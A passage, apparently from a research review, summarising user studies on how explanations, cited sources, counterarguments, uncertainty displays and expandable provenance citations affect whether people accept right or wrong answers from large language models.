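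Participants checked citations for only 9.8 percent of the answers that had them, even though hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This fits the view that checking is a sign of incomplete trust, but it doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because people may have checked the answers they already doubted.

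*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations and sources affect people's decisions. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with an AI that was right half of the time. The last column of the table shows what the results would be if people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time.

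| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants correct | Correct if the AI were 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 75% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 71% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 77% |

Explanations led people to follow more right answers and more wrong ones, and made them more confident in both cases. Sources alone led them to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. But the best aid depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is usually right, people lose more by rejecting good answers than by accepting bad ones, so anything that makes them agree with it more will improve their results, even if they get no better at finding errors.

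Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened one gave the correct answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, which could explain part of the difference. The sources were all real and mostly accurate, whereas few answers in the chat logs contained a link.

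Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Simple arithmetic would have shown that the share is about half. Participants still followed the wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent.

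Arguments against an answer may help people more than arguments for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve. When participants saw the answer alone, they accepted 61 percent of right answers and 53 percent of wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 75 and 58 percent. When participants saw arguments for and against, they accepted 68 percent of right answers and 47 percent of wrong ones.

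Participants who read the model's full reasoning were right as often as those who saw both sides (60 percent), but they accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. With only 25 people in each group, these differences could partly be due to chance. An applicant could try to get both sides by asking an assistant why a date it gave might be wrong, though the reply would come from the same model.

### Showing uncertainty and evidence

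An assistant could help users choose what to check by showing how confident it is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions, four of which the AI got wrong. One display gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another scored each step of the reasoning, and a third highlighted uncertain words in red. Participants could also open links or search the web.

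None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. People were right 66 percent of the time without a display and 62 to 65 percent of the time with one. The highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often (73 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent). Seeing scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, yet they opened links about 43 percent less often and searched the web about 28 percent less often than people who saw no scores. They apparently relied on the AI's uncertainty scores instead of checking an outside source. This is risky because models are often overconfident about wrong answers.

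Displays seem to work better when they show users the evidence itself. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people see the steps and results behind a chatbot's claims about data. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did with no explanation. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the code, perhaps because the steps were easier to follow.

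*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a similar approach to written sources. Readers can expand a citation in place to see the relevant excerpt, then expand that excerpt's own citations. In a laboratory study, people who used this design corrected AI-generated claims substantially better than people who could chat with an AI about the papers, with about the same effort. A similar assistant would show the applicant the line on the scholarship page that contains the deadline, together with the year at the top of the page. The applicant could compare the two in a few seconds and spot last year's date much more easily.
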